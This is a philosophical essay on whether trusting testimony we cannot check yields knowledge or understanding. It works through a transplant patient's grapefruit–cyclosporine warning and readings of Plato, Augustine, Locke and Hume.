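# Whether trusting a source we cannot check can give us understanding: Locke, Hume and the testimony of machines

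## Believing, knowing and understanding what one is told

Philosophers use the word testimony for anything said or written that presents something as true, from a witness's answer in court to a line in a textbook. Most of what people believe about history, medicine, distant countries and their own infancy came from testimony, often from someone whose grounds they could not have examined. Epistemologists ask when such beliefs are reasonable and when they amount to knowledge. Plato and Augustine wrote about this in antiquity, and David Hume and Thomas Reid gave the modern debate its two main positions in the eighteenth century. Philosophers have since also asked whether a person who accepts a fact only on someone else's word understands it. Computer systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect now raise these questions again.

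Suppose a woman with a transplanted kidney takes cyclosporine, a drug that keeps her body from rejecting the organ. Her pharmacist tells her not to drink grapefruit juice with it. He gives no reason, and she believes him. A week later she asks why. He explains that an enzyme in the small intestine breaks down part of the drug before it reaches the blood, and that the juice blocks this enzyme, so more of the drug gets through. He is right both times. *Grapefruit Juice and Some Drugs Don't Mix*, a consumer page from the FDA, the American drug regulator, lists cyclosporine among the affected drugs, names the enzyme as CYP3A4 and warns that too much drug in the blood can mean more side effects.

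### Testimony and deference

Testimony in this sense need not be formal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it happens whenever one person tells something to another. Some philosophers define it more narrowly. C. A. J. Coady (1992) required that the statement be evidence for what it states, that the speaker be competent to make it, and that it be directed to people who need evidence on an unsettled question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* objects with the example of a man who announces that people spontaneously combust all the time, though everyone knows he is unreliable on the subject. He seems to have testified, even though his word is no evidence. The broad definition can count his statement as testimony because it leaves open whether testimony deserves belief.

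It also covers the printed warning on the box of capsules. Defenders of the "assurance view" would object, because they hold that a hearer's right to believe comes partly from the speaker's personal guarantee, which can only be given intentionally. But suppose the next customer in the queue takes the same drug and overhears the pharmacist. The pharmacist has guaranteed her nothing, yet she seems to have as good a reason as the patient to avoid the juice. Jennifer Lackey (2008) used an eavesdropper of this kind to argue against the assurance view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and treats a reliable robot that is not free to lie as a possible testifier.

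Deference is believing something because a source says so, without weighing the source's grounds. The patient defers to the pharmacist when she puts the juice back on the shelf. She may still have judged how reliable he is, since she can remember whether his earlier advice was good. Linda Zagzebski (2012) defends a stronger doctrine, on which an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons. If the patient drank grapefruit juice with different pills for years and felt fine, that experience stops counting once the pharmacist has spoken. Lackey and other critics would count his word as a very strong reason alongside her others. They worry about a usually reliable authority who says something monstrous, and the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a pastor who teaches that women are inherently inferior to men. A hearer who has set aside all her other reasons has no grounds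 left for rejecting what he teaches.

### No access, no skill, no time

A source we cannot check is one whose grounds the hearer has no access to, no skill to follow or no time to examine.

Augustine gives an example of missing access in *On the Profit of Believing* (about 391; in English at New Advent). A son takes his mother's word for who his father is, and the word of midwives, nurses and servants for who his mother is. He cannot go back and look, though a laboratory could now settle the point. Readers can also lack the skill to check evidence that is public. Anyone may read a published drug trial, but a page of ratios between areas under concentration curves will not help a reader who has never seen such a ratio. Time is a limit too, and Coady pointed out that most of us could never confirm for ourselves more than a little of what we hear about history, medicine or biology.

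The patient at the counter probably lacks all three, and each needs a different remedy. If the manufacturer published its records, she would have access to them but still be unable to interpret them. A course in pharmacology would give her the skill, but years after she needed it. A pharmacologist could check the same trial in an afternoon, so "cannot check" always means that a particular hearer cannot. A hearer who cannot examine a source's grounds can sometimes examine its track record, the proportion of its past claims that someone has checked and found true.

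### Four questions

When somebody tells me something, I can ask:

1. May I believe it?
2. If I do, and it is true, do I thereby know it?
3. Do I thereby understand it?
4. Can believing it now lead me to understand it later?

Much of the quarrelling over testimony comes from treating an answer to one of these as an answer to another.

Two accounts disagree about when a hearer may believe what she is told. On the inductive account, which philosophers now call reductionism and trace to Hume, testimony deserves belief only to the extent that experience shows such reports to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. On the default-trust account, or anti-reductionism, which comes from Reid, a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt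 it. The patient easily meets the default-trust condition, since nothing suggests that the pharmacist is confused or joking. She may meet the inductive one too, if his advice has served her well before. It is harder to say how much of her confidence in pharmacists is independent of testimony, since she has never seen one sit an exam.

The patient may be entitled to believe what she is told without knowing it. Sanford Goldberg (2010) describes two cases in which Wilma hears from her old and reliable friend Fred that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first, Fred knows this. In the second, he is making it up, for the first time in his life, but Barney happens to have been there anyway. Wilma has the same grounds in both cases and believes just as reasonably, but only in the first does she seem to know. Similarly, a pharmacist might mistake the patient for another customer and give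 her the warning meant for that customer's drug. If the warning happens to apply to her own drug too, her belief is reasonable but true only by luck. Some philosophers apply different standards to justification and knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Audi (1997) requires much more of a hearer for her belief to be justified than for it to count as knowledge.

Understanding here means understanding why something is so, which requires grasping how the reasons or causes of a fact produce it, well enough to explain the fact and apply the explanation to similar cases. The patient lacked this, although she fully understood the pharmacist's sentence the first time. Augustine has the everyday sense of understanding someone's words in mind when he remarks, in a passage that Commonweal prints, that nobody can believe a preacher without at least understanding the language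 he speaks.

People can know a fact without understanding it even when they discovered it themselves, although this happens very easily with testimony. According to *Drug Bioavailability Enhancing Agents of Natural Origin (Bioenhancers)*, researchers found the grapefruit effect by accident in 1989. They were studying whether alcohol interacts with felodipine, a blood-pressure drug, and used the juice to hide the taste of the alcohol. Felodipine levels came out too high. In a follow-up with a single volunteer, they were more than five times as high with juice as with water. The researchers had measured this themselves and still had to find out why it happened.

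### What the patient can do after each telling

With only the bare instruction, she can obey it and repeat it to a friend on the same drug. That is valuable, because obeying it may protect her kidney. But if she goes into hospital and the nurses give her cyclosporine through a drip, she has no basis for working out whether the juice still matters. She can only avoid it to be safe or ask someone.

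Once she has the explanation, she can work out that the juice should make little difference to a drug given straight into a vein. The juice blocks an enzyme in the intestine, and a drug given this way reaches the blood without passing through the intestinal wall. Her prediction fits the evidence in *Cyclosporine and Herbal Supplement Interactions*. Researchers have reported rises of more than 60% in cyclosporine levels after grapefruit juice, but only when patients swallowed the drug.

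Other fruit is harder to judge. The instruction mentions grapefruit, so she might avoid all citrus or only grapefruit, but either would be a guess. The explanation lets her see that she should ask whether the other fruit also blocks the enzyme, but to answer that she needs to know that the blocking comes mainly from a family of chemicals called furanocoumarins. Stouras, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge and Importance of Integrating Drug–Nutrient–Genome Interactions in Personalized Cardiovascular Healthcare*, describe a test in which grapefruit juice without its furanocoumarins left felodipine levels unchanged. For her own drug, the pooled trials in *Food–Drug Interactions with Fruit Juices* show that pomelo juice raised cyclosporine levels and orange juice did not, perhaps because orange juice lacks grapefruit's derivatives of bergamottin, one of the furanocoumarins. But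 the FDA warns that Seville oranges, the kind used in marmalade, might act like grapefruit.

A patient's understanding can depend on one word of an explanation. The patient heard "not with the capsules" and might reasonably drink her juice at breakfast and take a capsule at night. "The juice blocks the enzyme" will not correct her, because a blockage might clear within the hour. The juice permanently disables the enzyme, and the body needs time to replace it. Stouras and colleagues report that recovery after an ordinary serving has a half-time of about a day and can take up to three days to complete. If the pharmacist had said "destroys" instead of "blocks", she might have realized that juice at breakfast could still affect a capsule taken at night.

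An explanation can also lead a hearer to false conclusions. If the patient concludes that grapefruit juice raises the level of any drug it affects, she will be wrong about fexofenadine, a hay-fever drug. The juice interferes with the proteins that carry fexofenadine into the body, so less of the drug reaches the blood. The explanation could mislead her about pomegranate in a different way. Laboratory work suggested that pomegranate inhibits CYP3A4 much as grapefruit does, but when healthy volunteers took it with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the expected effect did not appear.

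Even her reasoning about the drip, the best thing she got from the explanation, needs a caveat that the pharmacist may not have known. Aurinsalo, Lapatto-Reiniluoto and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated Intake of Grapefruit Juice Inhibits CYP2B6, CYP2C9, CYP2C19, and CYP3A4*, had eleven volunteers drink 200 millilitres of juice three times a day for three days. Their total exposure to simvastatin rose fivefold. The juice also weakened an enzyme found mostly in the liver, which suggests that its active compounds get past the intestine. Drugs from a drip pass through the liver too, so the juice might also affect them. The trial does not refute the patient's inference, because the volunteers swallowed every drug and cyclosporine was not among them, but it makes the inference less safe for someone who drinks the juice all day.

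So the patient understands more than she did, though some of what she understands is a simplification. She also took the second telling on trust, just like the first. She has never seen the enzyme, and if the pharmacist had invented it, she would have reasoned from it just as confidently. A customer with no curiosity could memorize his explanation and still have no idea what to say about the drip. This is why philosophers disagree over whether a speaker can pass on understanding at all. Pessimists hold that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding, and optimists hold that it can pass on both.

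### Locke, Hume and Augustine

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke treated other people's opinions as an inferior substitute for knowledge. He held that adopting them gives us no more knowledge, even when they happen to be true. To know something, he thought, we have to see its truth for ourselves.

Hume saw trust in witnesses as an extension of induction, the reasoning by which people expect the future to resemble the past. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he bases our confidence in testimony entirely on our experience that reports usually match the facts.

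Augustine held that, at least in religion, people who cannot yet follow the reasons must first believe on authority, and that believing makes them fit to receive those reasons. He still distinguished belief from understanding: "What then we understand, we owe to reason; what we believe, to authority."

The three are partly answering different questions. Hume asks when we may believe what we are told, Locke denies that borrowed opinion is knowledge, and Augustine is mainly concerned with what belief can lead to. One person could hold a version of all three views about the patient: she may believe the pharmacist because pharmacists have mostly been right, she does not yet have his knowledge, and believing him is a step towards getting it. But Locke's denial that she knows conflicts with most present-day work on testimony, which assumes that we learn a great deal by being told. Hume and Augustine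 also disagree about beginners, since Hume wants experience to come before trust and Augustine thinks that some learners must trust before they can judge.

The grapefruit case does little to support Augustine's claim that belief is necessary for understanding. A suspicious patient could have disbelieved the pharmacist, looked up the enzyme to prove him wrong, and understood it just as well. Belief did keep the trusting patient off the juice during the week she had no explanation, and it gave her something to ask about. The claim is more plausible where a learner has to practise for a long time before the reasons mean anything to her, which is how Augustine thought of religion. He did not apply it to everything, and in the passage that Commonweal prints he says that we believe some things only once we understand them, and understand others only once we believe them.

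## Plato and Augustine: belief on authority as a step towards understanding

Ancient philosophers mostly thought that hearsay could give true opinions but not knowledge. *Augustine's Development on Testimonial Knowledge* (Siebert 2018) begins with Heraclitus, who said that eyes are surer witnesses than ears. Siebert identifies two kinds of reason for this view of hearsay. Some philosophers thought a knower must see a truth with her own mind. Others, for reasons Siebert calls empiricist, thought knowledge must trace back to experience. Plato's two best-known examples seem to involve both ideas, and scholars still disagree about which one he had in mind.

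### The jury and the road to Larissa

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato's dialogue about knowledge, Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true belief. Socrates answers with the example of an Athenian law court, where a skilled speaker persuades the jurors of what really happened in a robbery they did not see. They reach the right verdict and their belief is true, but Socrates denies that they know what happened, and he concludes that knowledge must be something other than true belief.

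He gives two reasons. The court's clock leaves the speaker too little time to teach the jurors, so he can only persuade them. Also, a robbery is something a person can know only by having seen it. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, sets out the difficulty that Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, found with these reasons. A longer trial might give the jurors knowledge if they lack it only because time ran out, but it could not do so if only an eyewitness can know.

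Burnyeat concluded that Plato was more interested in understanding than in evidence, and that Plato thought a person must be able to explain something to know it. This fits the remark about teaching, but it fits the eyewitness badly, because someone who sees a mugging can know who did it without knowing why.

Nawar points out that Socrates requires seeing only for certain things, so people might learn other things in other ways. He reads the complaint about time as a second argument that a hurried speech would not teach the jurors about the robbery even if they could learn about it without having seen it. On his account, seeing and learning both produce knowledge because the knower gets things right through her own ability, whereas a juror swayed by a speech gets them right through the speaker's ability. I think this reading makes better sense of the passage, though it depends on what Plato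 says elsewhere about how passive an orator's audience is. It also leaves open what Socrates would say about a juror who compared the witnesses carefully and made up her own mind.

In the *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to Larissa, a town in Thessaly, because he has travelled it. Another man has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road it is, perhaps because someone gave him directions. Either could guide others there, so Socrates has to explain why anyone should value knowledge more than correct opinion. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless tied down. Opinions also wander off, he says, until a person ties them down by "reasoning about the cause".

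The man with the correct opinion seems at first to lack only the experience of having made the journey, and then to lack an explanation. These are different, since a traveller may remember every turning without being able to explain anything about the road. But either would make a man's opinion more secure. If a confident stranger points the other way, the man who has only heard directions may change his mind, but the traveller will not.

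### Why Augustine thought that words do not teach

Augustine wrote *De magistro* ("The Teacher") between 388 and 391 as a dialogue with his teenage son Adeodatus. It ends with the claim that nobody learns anything from words. Nawar (2015) goes through the argument passage by passage in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*.

Adeodatus starts from the opposite view, that nobody can teach anything without signs. If someone asks what walking is and his teacher walks a few steps, the learner might think that walking means going exactly that far. Augustine replies with the example of a man who has never heard of bird-catching and watches a bird-catcher at work. If the man is intelligent enough, he will grasp the whole craft from the part he sees. People can therefore learn at least some things without signs.

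Augustine then asks whether signs ever teach. He takes a rare word from the Book of Daniel, *sarabarae*, which he understood as a kind of head-covering. The sound alone does not show him what the thing is. If someone explains that it covers the head, he can follow only because he has already seen heads and coverings. A familiar word can remind him of something, and an unfamiliar one can at most prompt him to find out what it means, but in both cases he learns about the thing itself by encountering it.

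This seems to overlook how often we learn something new from words we already understand. Nawar gives the example of a neighbour who says, "your cat ate my parrot". The cat's owner already knew what cats and parrots were, but she learns something about her own cat. Augustine discusses a similar case, the story in Daniel of three boys who came unharmed out of King Nebuchadnezzar's furnace. He already knew what boys, kings and furnaces were, but the story told him that this event had happened. He answers that he believes it happened but does not know it.

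The last step concerns truths that the mind can examine for itself. If Augustine says that he has seen a man fly, a trusting hearer may believe him but will not know that it is true. If Augustine says that wise men are better than fools, the hearer is certain of it, but only because he has thought about it and found it true. Pupils likewise compare what a teacher says with a truth inside themselves, and Augustine thinks that they learn at that moment. He identifies this truth, the inner teacher, with Christ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Augustine of Hippo* treats the argument as a version of a paradox from the *Meno*, about how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Plato had answered that the soul remembers what it once knew, whereas Augustine answers that God gives the mind the light by which it sees.

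By any ordinary standard, the cat's owner has learned what happened to the parrot, so the argument about the furnace works only if "learning" means something very demanding. Motloch, in *Signs, language and knowledge in Augustine's De Magistro*, also traces the dialogue's sceptical conclusion to Augustine's strict requirements for justification.

### Believing first

Although Augustine held that words cannot make a pupil see the truth, he defended belief on authority in *On the Profit of Believing*, which he wrote for his friend Honoratus. Years earlier he had drawn Honoratus towards the Manichees, a dualist religious movement with Persian origins. It had attracted them both by promising to make the truth clear before asking anyone for faith. Augustine followed the Manichees for nearly nine years and came to think that they were better at refuting other people than at proving their own doctrines.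 Honoratus still objected that the Catholic Church told people to believe first.

Augustine begins his defence by separating understanding, belief and opinion. He holds that understanding is never a fault, and that belief is sometimes one, such as when a person believes others too easily. Opinion, by which he means thinking that one knows what one does not, is always a fault. For example, Augustine believes that Cicero had the conspirators put to death, but he is aware that he cannot know it. Someone who believed the same thing and thought he knew it would be wrong about his own state of mind. That mistake does practical harm in any subject that people can study, because someone who thinks he already knows will not try to learn.

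Honoratus might still ask for the reasons straight away. Augustine replies that few people can follow the reasons that lead to knowledge of God, and that it would be wrong to turn the others away. They have to begin with what they can do, which is to believe and live by certain rules until their minds are ready. He wants even those few to begin this way, because hardly anyone judges his own ability correctly and overconfident people would copy them if they went straight to the reasons.

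Augustine also thinks it is unfair for a pupil to refuse all trust, because the teacher cannot look into the pupil's heart and has to take the pupil's word that he is sincere. He adds that people put up with a long and tiring search only if they believe there is something to find, just as sick people accept unpleasant treatment because they expect to recover.

Augustine liked to support this order with a verse from Isaiah, which read in his Latin Bible, "Unless you believe, you shall not understand." He quotes it in *De magistro* to show that the prophet distinguished believing from understanding and made understanding depend on belief. In a later sermon he calls faith a step towards understanding, and understanding the reward of faith. The verse is weak support for a theory of learning, because in the Hebrew Isaiah is telling King Ahaz, who is afraid of an invasion, that he will not stand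 firm unless he has faith. Augustine knew of a Latin translation closer to this and thought there was something to learn from both.

Even in Augustine's own translation, the verse could mean two things. It could mean that everyone who understands something also believes it, as he says elsewhere. That is true of any subject: nobody understands why grapefruit juice raises the level of a drug while denying that it does. But for his case against the Manichees, he needs the stronger claim that belief on someone's authority has to come before understanding. The suspicious patient who looked up the enzyme to prove her pharmacist wrong ended up believing him because of what she had found out, not on his authority.

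### Does testimony give knowledge after all?

In the *Retractationes*, a review of his own books written late in life, Augustine returns to his remark that we owe understanding to reason and belief to authority. He worries that it might make people afraid to use the word "know" in its ordinary sense. Strictly, he says, we know only what the mind grasps by firm reasoning. But people need not hesitate to say that they know what trustworthy witnesses have told them, as long as they remember the difference.

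King and Ballantyne (2009), in *Augustine on Testimony*, likewise credit Augustine with giving testimony a place in human thinking "at least in his later writings". Siebert presents the change as a development in Augustine's view of testimonial knowledge. Nawar sees no radical change, since even in the later works Augustine keeps a strict sense of "know" that testimony does not satisfy. The passage in the *Retractationes* supports Nawar's reading, because Augustine relaxes his rule for using the word "know" but keeps his old distinction.

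In the same passage, Augustine slightly misquoted himself. He had originally written that we owe what we *understand* to reason, but here he wrote what we *know*. Burnyeat (1987), in *Wittgenstein and Augustine De Magistro*, took this to mean that real knowledge, for Augustine, was understanding. On his reading of *De magistro*, one person can give another a piece of information and an excellent reason to believe it, but cannot understand it for him. A pupil can recite a mathematical proof perfectly and still have to work out for himself how the steps fit together.

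Many scholars have followed Burnyeat, but Nawar thinks that Burnyeat misread the dialogue. If Augustine used the two words interchangeably, he may have meant no more by "understand" than "know". Elsewhere, his favourite examples of knowledge include "this looks white to me" and "three threes are nine", which people can know without being able to explain them. Burnyeat's reading also does not account for why words cannot teach someone what walking is, since knowing what walking is does not require an explanation either. And when Augustine says that he does not know the furnace story, he means that he lacks certain proof that it happened, not that nobody has told him why the king was so cruel.

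Nawar and Burnyeat therefore disagree about which reasons the hearer is missing. Burnyeat thinks she lacks the reasons why something is so, while Nawar thinks she lacks a grasp of reasons for believing it that are good enough to rule out error and survive questioning. The researchers who discovered the grapefruit effect, for example, had good reasons for believing in it before they knew why it happened.

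I think Nawar is right about the furnace and the flying man. Burnyeat's claim about teaching may still be true, and present-day philosophers who doubt that testimony can give understanding defend a similar claim, but *De magistro* supports them less than its reputation suggests.

### Is trust necessary, or only useful?

Aristotle remarks in the *Sophistical Refutations*, where he distinguishes teaching from debate, that a learner must believe. A debater argues from what his opponent already accepts, but a teacher starts from the principles of the subject, which a beginner cannot yet judge. Thomas Aquinas quotes the remark in his *Summa Theologiae*, where he argues that people can reach the vision of God only if they first believe God as a pupil believes his teacher. Wittgenstein later wrote that a child learns by believing the adult.

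Plato had already described a lesson in which the student does not have to take the answer on trust. In the *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy says four feet, then sees that this would give sixteen square feet when he needs eight. He tries three feet and gets nine. Socrates draws in the diagonals, and the boy sees that a square built on one of them has the right area. Throughout, Socrates tells the boy to say only what he thinks. Socrates admits that the boy has only true opinions so far and would need more questioning before he had knowledge. That questioning would not require more trust, though the boy does depend on Socrates to choose the questions and draw the crucial lines.

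The boy's problem takes a few minutes and he can inspect all of it. Augustine is thinking of a search that lasts for years, which is harder to sustain without trust. Even so, his arguments don't show that everyone needs trust. A prospector can dig for gold without believing he will find any, if he thinks the chance is worth the work. A pupil can suppose that an axiom is true to see what follows from it. A music student can practise scales every day while doubting that her teacher has chosen the best method. In each case hope, or a willingness to try, is enough without the belief Augustine asks for. He is probably right that most people would give up sooner without some confidence in their teacher, but that shows only that trust is useful, or at most that certain people need it.

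Augustine comes close to admitting this. He says a wise man does not need the authority of miracles and crowds, and he asks able students to begin with belief partly for the sake of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have thought in his earliest dialogues that highly educated people could outgrow authority in this life. He gave up that hope later, when he came to think that sin leaves everyone needing guidance.

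Augustine has a better case that trust is necessary for understanding in religion because, for him, the obstacle is partly moral. A soul attached to the wrong things cannot see the truth, and only a changed life can clean it, so someone who demands to see the truth first in order to become clean has the order backwards. Someone who only pretended to trust God as an experiment might not change in the required way. A reader who does not share this view of the soul has no reason to extend the argument to chemistry, where a student's vices may make her lazy but do not make her unable to see the truth about an enzyme.

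### How to choose an authority

Suppose a beginner does need a teacher. The Manichees and the Catholics both claim to teach the truth, and she cannot follow the reasons that would settle which of them does. Augustine holds that a sign is useless to someone who does not already know what it signifies, a principle he also uses in *De magistro*. A man who owns no gold can recognize it in someone else's hand because he can see it, but wisdom is visible only to the mind, and anyone who sees it already has it. A fool therefore cannot identify a wise man, although he needs one more than anyone else does.

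Augustine says that in religion only God can solve this problem. If God cares about human affairs, we may hope that he has set up some authority and marked it in ways that even fools can notice, through miracles and a multitude of followers. Augustine thinks that the great miracles belonged to an earlier time, since people would stop marvelling at them if they happened every day. When he explains why he believed in Christ, he mentions a report strengthened by numbers, agreement and antiquity.

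These marks are supposed to tell the seeker where to begin. Augustine says she should try the Catholic Church first because it is the largest and best known, but he leaves open whether it teaches the truth. He compares religion with the study of rhetoric. Crowds of students read Cicero and very few become good speakers, but nobody avoids Cicero for that reason. He also advises her to learn about a book from people who value it. Nobody would study Archimedes' geometry with Epicurus, who attacked it and, in Augustine's view, did not understand it.

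This is reasonable as a way of deciding where to look, but much weaker as evidence of truth. A thousand people who all believe because one teacher told them so add little to that teacher's word. Augustine notes that the laws of his day had become Christian. He does not want this to settle the matter, but laws can enlarge a following whether or not its doctrines are true. He dismisses the Manichees as few, turbulent and new, but a first-century Roman could have said the same about the Christians. Augustine would answer that the first Christians had seen miracles. By his time, though, people knew of those miracles through reports, many of which came from the Church whose authority was in question. Appealing to Christianity's age does not help much either, since Judaism was older.

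Augustine has a sharper argument against the Manichees in particular. They told people to believe in Christ, but people believed in Christ only because of what the wider Christian world had reported. The Manichees then said that this same Christian world was lying about them and about what Christ taught. Augustine asks why he should trust these witnesses about Christ, whom they never saw, and distrust them about everything else. This question is awkward for the Manichees, especially because they had promised to rely on reason. But it does not show that the Church is right, since a hearer can trust people about an event and doubt their interpretation of it.

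Much of Augustine's argument applies outside religion. People can believe what they are told without fault if they remember that they do not know it. Beginners in any difficult subject will meet reasons they cannot yet assess, and they will have trouble telling a real expert from an impostor. Outside religion we lose Augustine's assurance that God would provide a trustworthy authority, but in many subjects the learner can instead judge an adviser by their track record. A patient who cannot judge pharmacology may be able to see whether other patients got better, much as Augustine's poor man can see the gold.

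Augustine's break with the Manichees suggests another test of a teacher, which is whether the learner comes to understand what the teacher promised to explain. The Manichees had promised him reasons, and they told him that a celebrated teacher would come and explain everything that troubled him. When the man arrived, Augustine found him eloquent but otherwise no better than the other Manichees. A learner can apply this test to any teacher who promises understanding, though it took Augustine nearly nine years. The test would be harder to apply to the Church he chose instead, because he came to hold that people will truly understand God only after this life.

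## Locke: opinions taken on trust are not knowledge

Augustine would not say, strictly speaking, that he knew what other people had told him, but he thought believing them was often the right way to begin. John Locke was at least as strict about knowledge and far more suspicious of beginning with trust. The last book of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) is about what people can know, how little that is, and how they should form opinions about everything else.

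### Knowing as seeing for oneself

For Locke, to know something is to perceive that ideas agree or disagree. Anyone who compares white with black sees immediately that they differ. But nobody can see at a glance that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, so the mind has to look for further ideas that connect the two. The usual proof draws a line through the triangle's top corner, parallel to its base. The angles between this line and the triangle's two sides equal the angles at the base, and together with the angle at the top they form a straight line, which is two right angles. Only someone who follows a proof perceives this agreement, so a person who believes the theorem without following one does not know it, however firmly he believes it.

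It follows that nobody can know anything on another person's behalf. A teacher can draw the line and point at the angles, but the pupil has to compare them herself. Augustine had said much the same about pupils, but he thought they needed an inner teacher, whereas Locke thinks the mind's natural power of perceiving is enough.

His standard excludes much more than testimony. The senses give us knowledge of things only while they are in front of us. When Locke is alone at his desk, he does not strictly know that other people still exist, though he thinks it so likely that he does not doubt it. Present-day philosophers reply that we know a great deal from testimony, but few of them think that knowledge requires this kind of certainty, so part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means.

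Locke is more generous to memory, and this position is harder to defend. A man may have followed the proof about the triangle years ago and now remember only that it convinced him. Locke once thought this state lay between opinion and knowledge, but in the *Essay* he counts it as knowledge. The man remembers seeing that the theorem was true, and relations between the same ideas never change, so it is still true. Newton likewise knows the propositions in his own book even when he does not have the whole chain of reasoning in mind.

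But one of Newton's readers could argue in nearly the same way that Newton once saw that the proposition was true, that such truths never change, and that it is therefore true now. Locke would answer that the reader has only probable grounds for thinking that Newton saw it. That is right, but the forgetful man might be misremembering, and Locke admits that memory decays. Someone who hears that many mathematicians have checked a theorem may have better grounds for believing it than a man who vaguely remembers being convinced by a proof at school.

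### Fairy money

Locke's best-known remarks on borrowed opinion come much earlier, in Book I of the *Essay* (I.iv.22 in the numbering of 1690, I.iv.23 or I.iii.24 in later editions). Having just attacked the doctrine that people are born with certain principles in their minds, he expects critics to accuse him of pulling up the foundations of knowledge. He answers that people would make more progress if they considered things for themselves, because "we may as rationally hope to see with other Mens Eyes" as know by other men's understandings. Locke points out that nobody ever thought Aristotle knowledgeable because he blindly repeated someone else's opinions, so repeating Aristotle's cannot make anyone else a philosopher. He compares borrowed learning to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand and "will be but Leaves and Dust when it comes to use."

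The comparison with eyes is fair but proves little. A ship's captain cannot see with the lookout's eyes, but he can turn the ship when the lookout shouts that there are rocks ahead. The comparison with fairy money goes further, because it implies that opinions taken on trust fail when we use them. The captain's opinion does not fail, since he can turn the ship as well as if he had seen the rocks himself. Likewise, the bare instruction about grapefruit juice was enough for the transplant patient until she faced a new question, such as the one about the drip.

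Locke seems to have had questions of that kind in mind, since he is writing about "rational and contemplative Knowledge" and about the sciences, where people have to extend what they have learned to new problems. He does not say a captain should ignore his lookout.

### The man who takes the geometer's word

In Book IV, Locke imagines two men who believe that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One has followed the proof. The other never took the trouble, but he heard a mathematician of good reputation state the theorem. Locke does not criticise the second man, because the mathematician rarely says anything false or beyond his knowledge, especially about mathematics, and so his word is evidence that usually leads to the truth. Still, the second man has only probability, because his reason for believing is "something extraneous to the thing". He relies on the mathematician's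 honesty and competence, which would give him the same reason to believe a theorem about circles.

The trusting man can still use the theorem to work out other results, such as that the angles of a four-sided figure add up to four right angles, since he can cut the figure into two triangles. But suppose a triangle on a globe runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back up to the Pole. All three of its angles are right angles. The man who followed the proof can trace the failure to the step that draws a parallel line, because the straightest lines on a globe always meet. The trusting man can only wonder whether the mathematician was wrong.

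In geometry, then, what Locke calls knowledge comes close to understanding why a theorem is true, though not every proof explains its theorem as well as this one does. Outside geometry, a person can know that something is so without understanding why. Locke says that a person who sees a man walking on ice knows that the man is doing so, yet this person may have no idea why water freezes. Locke, like Augustine on Nawar's reading, asks whether the knower has sufficient grounds of her own. In subjects with proofs, those grounds often include the explanation.

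### When to believe a witness

Locke thought that we mostly have to go by what is probable rather than what we know. Someone who refused to eat until he had proof that the food would nourish him could do little, he says, but "sit still and perish". We judge what is probable, in his view, by how well a claim fits our own experience and by what other people testify about theirs. In weighing testimony, he wants us to consider how many witnesses there are, how honest and skilled they are, whether the details fit together and whether anyone contradicts them. If the testimony comes from a book, we should also ask what its author was trying to achieve. This is already close to the inductive account that philosophers trace to Hume.

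Locke's main example is ice. If someone reports seeing a man walk on frozen water in England during a hard winter, an English listener will readily believe him, because it fits what usually happens. For a listener from the tropics who has never heard of such a thing, belief depends entirely on the witness. Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam about Holland. The king believed a number of strange things until the ambassador said that water there sometimes grew hard enough to bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed him so far because he took him for a sober, fair man, "but now I am sure you lie."

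Locke does not say that the king reasoned badly. All the water the king had ever seen was liquid, but he had seen it only in a warm country, which told him little about cold ones, and he considered the witness honest. By Locke's rules, he had reason to doubt the story or to ask other Dutchmen about it, but hardly to be sure that it was a lie. The claim might have seemed less foreign to his experience if the ambassador had explained that great cold hardens water just as cooling hardens melted wax, which the king had presumably seen. Hume later used a similar story about an Indian prince.

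Locke also ranks the degrees of belief that good testimony can produce. The highest is assurance, which we have when every report agrees with everyone's constant experience, as when all Englishmen say that it froze last winter. He thinks we hardly distinguish this from knowledge. The next is confidence, as when every historian says that Tiberius put his private advantage before the public's. This is extremely probable, because experience shows that most men do the same. Sometimes experience favours neither outcome, as with whether a bird will fly left or right. Even then, Locke thinks, we cannot help believing honest witnesses who agree, and he puts Julius Caesar's victory over Pompey in this class.

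Locke offers no precise rule for cases where witnesses contradict experience or each other. A careful person may end up anywhere from belief, through conjecture and doubt, to disbelief. Locke makes one exception: the strangeness of miracles that suit God's purposes does not count against a good witness.

### Other people's opinions

Locke distinguishes testimony, in which a witness reports what he has observed, from what he calls the opinion of others. People often believe something only because their friends, party or country believe it, and Locke denies that this is a true ground of probability. If it were, he says, people would have reason to be "Heathens in Japan, Mahometans in Turkey, Papists in Spain". He later claims that relying on such authority keeps more people in error than all the other false measures of probability together, and that a man would do better to choose his opinions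 by tossing a coin.

This is a good argument against inheriting a religion. The doctrines contradict one another, so they cannot all be true, yet each believer has the same kind of reason for his own. But the geometer's word is also an opinion, since he is giving a conclusion he worked out rather than reporting an event he witnessed. Locke accepts it because the geometer is skilled and usually right about such things. So common opinion is a poor guide when we have no sign that the people who hold it ever found anything out. An expert's track record can be such a sign, and then believing him is much better than tossing a coin.

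### How hearsay weakens

According to Locke, English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but not a copy of that copy, however credible its witnesses. He applies the same rule to all testimony. A credible man's word for what he knows is good proof, but the proof is weaker when a second man repeats it on the first man's word, and weaker still when a third man does. Augustine had counted a report's age in its favour, but Locke complains of people who treat a claim as certain because others have repeated it for a thousand years, even though a sensible contemporary of the first witness would have doubted it.

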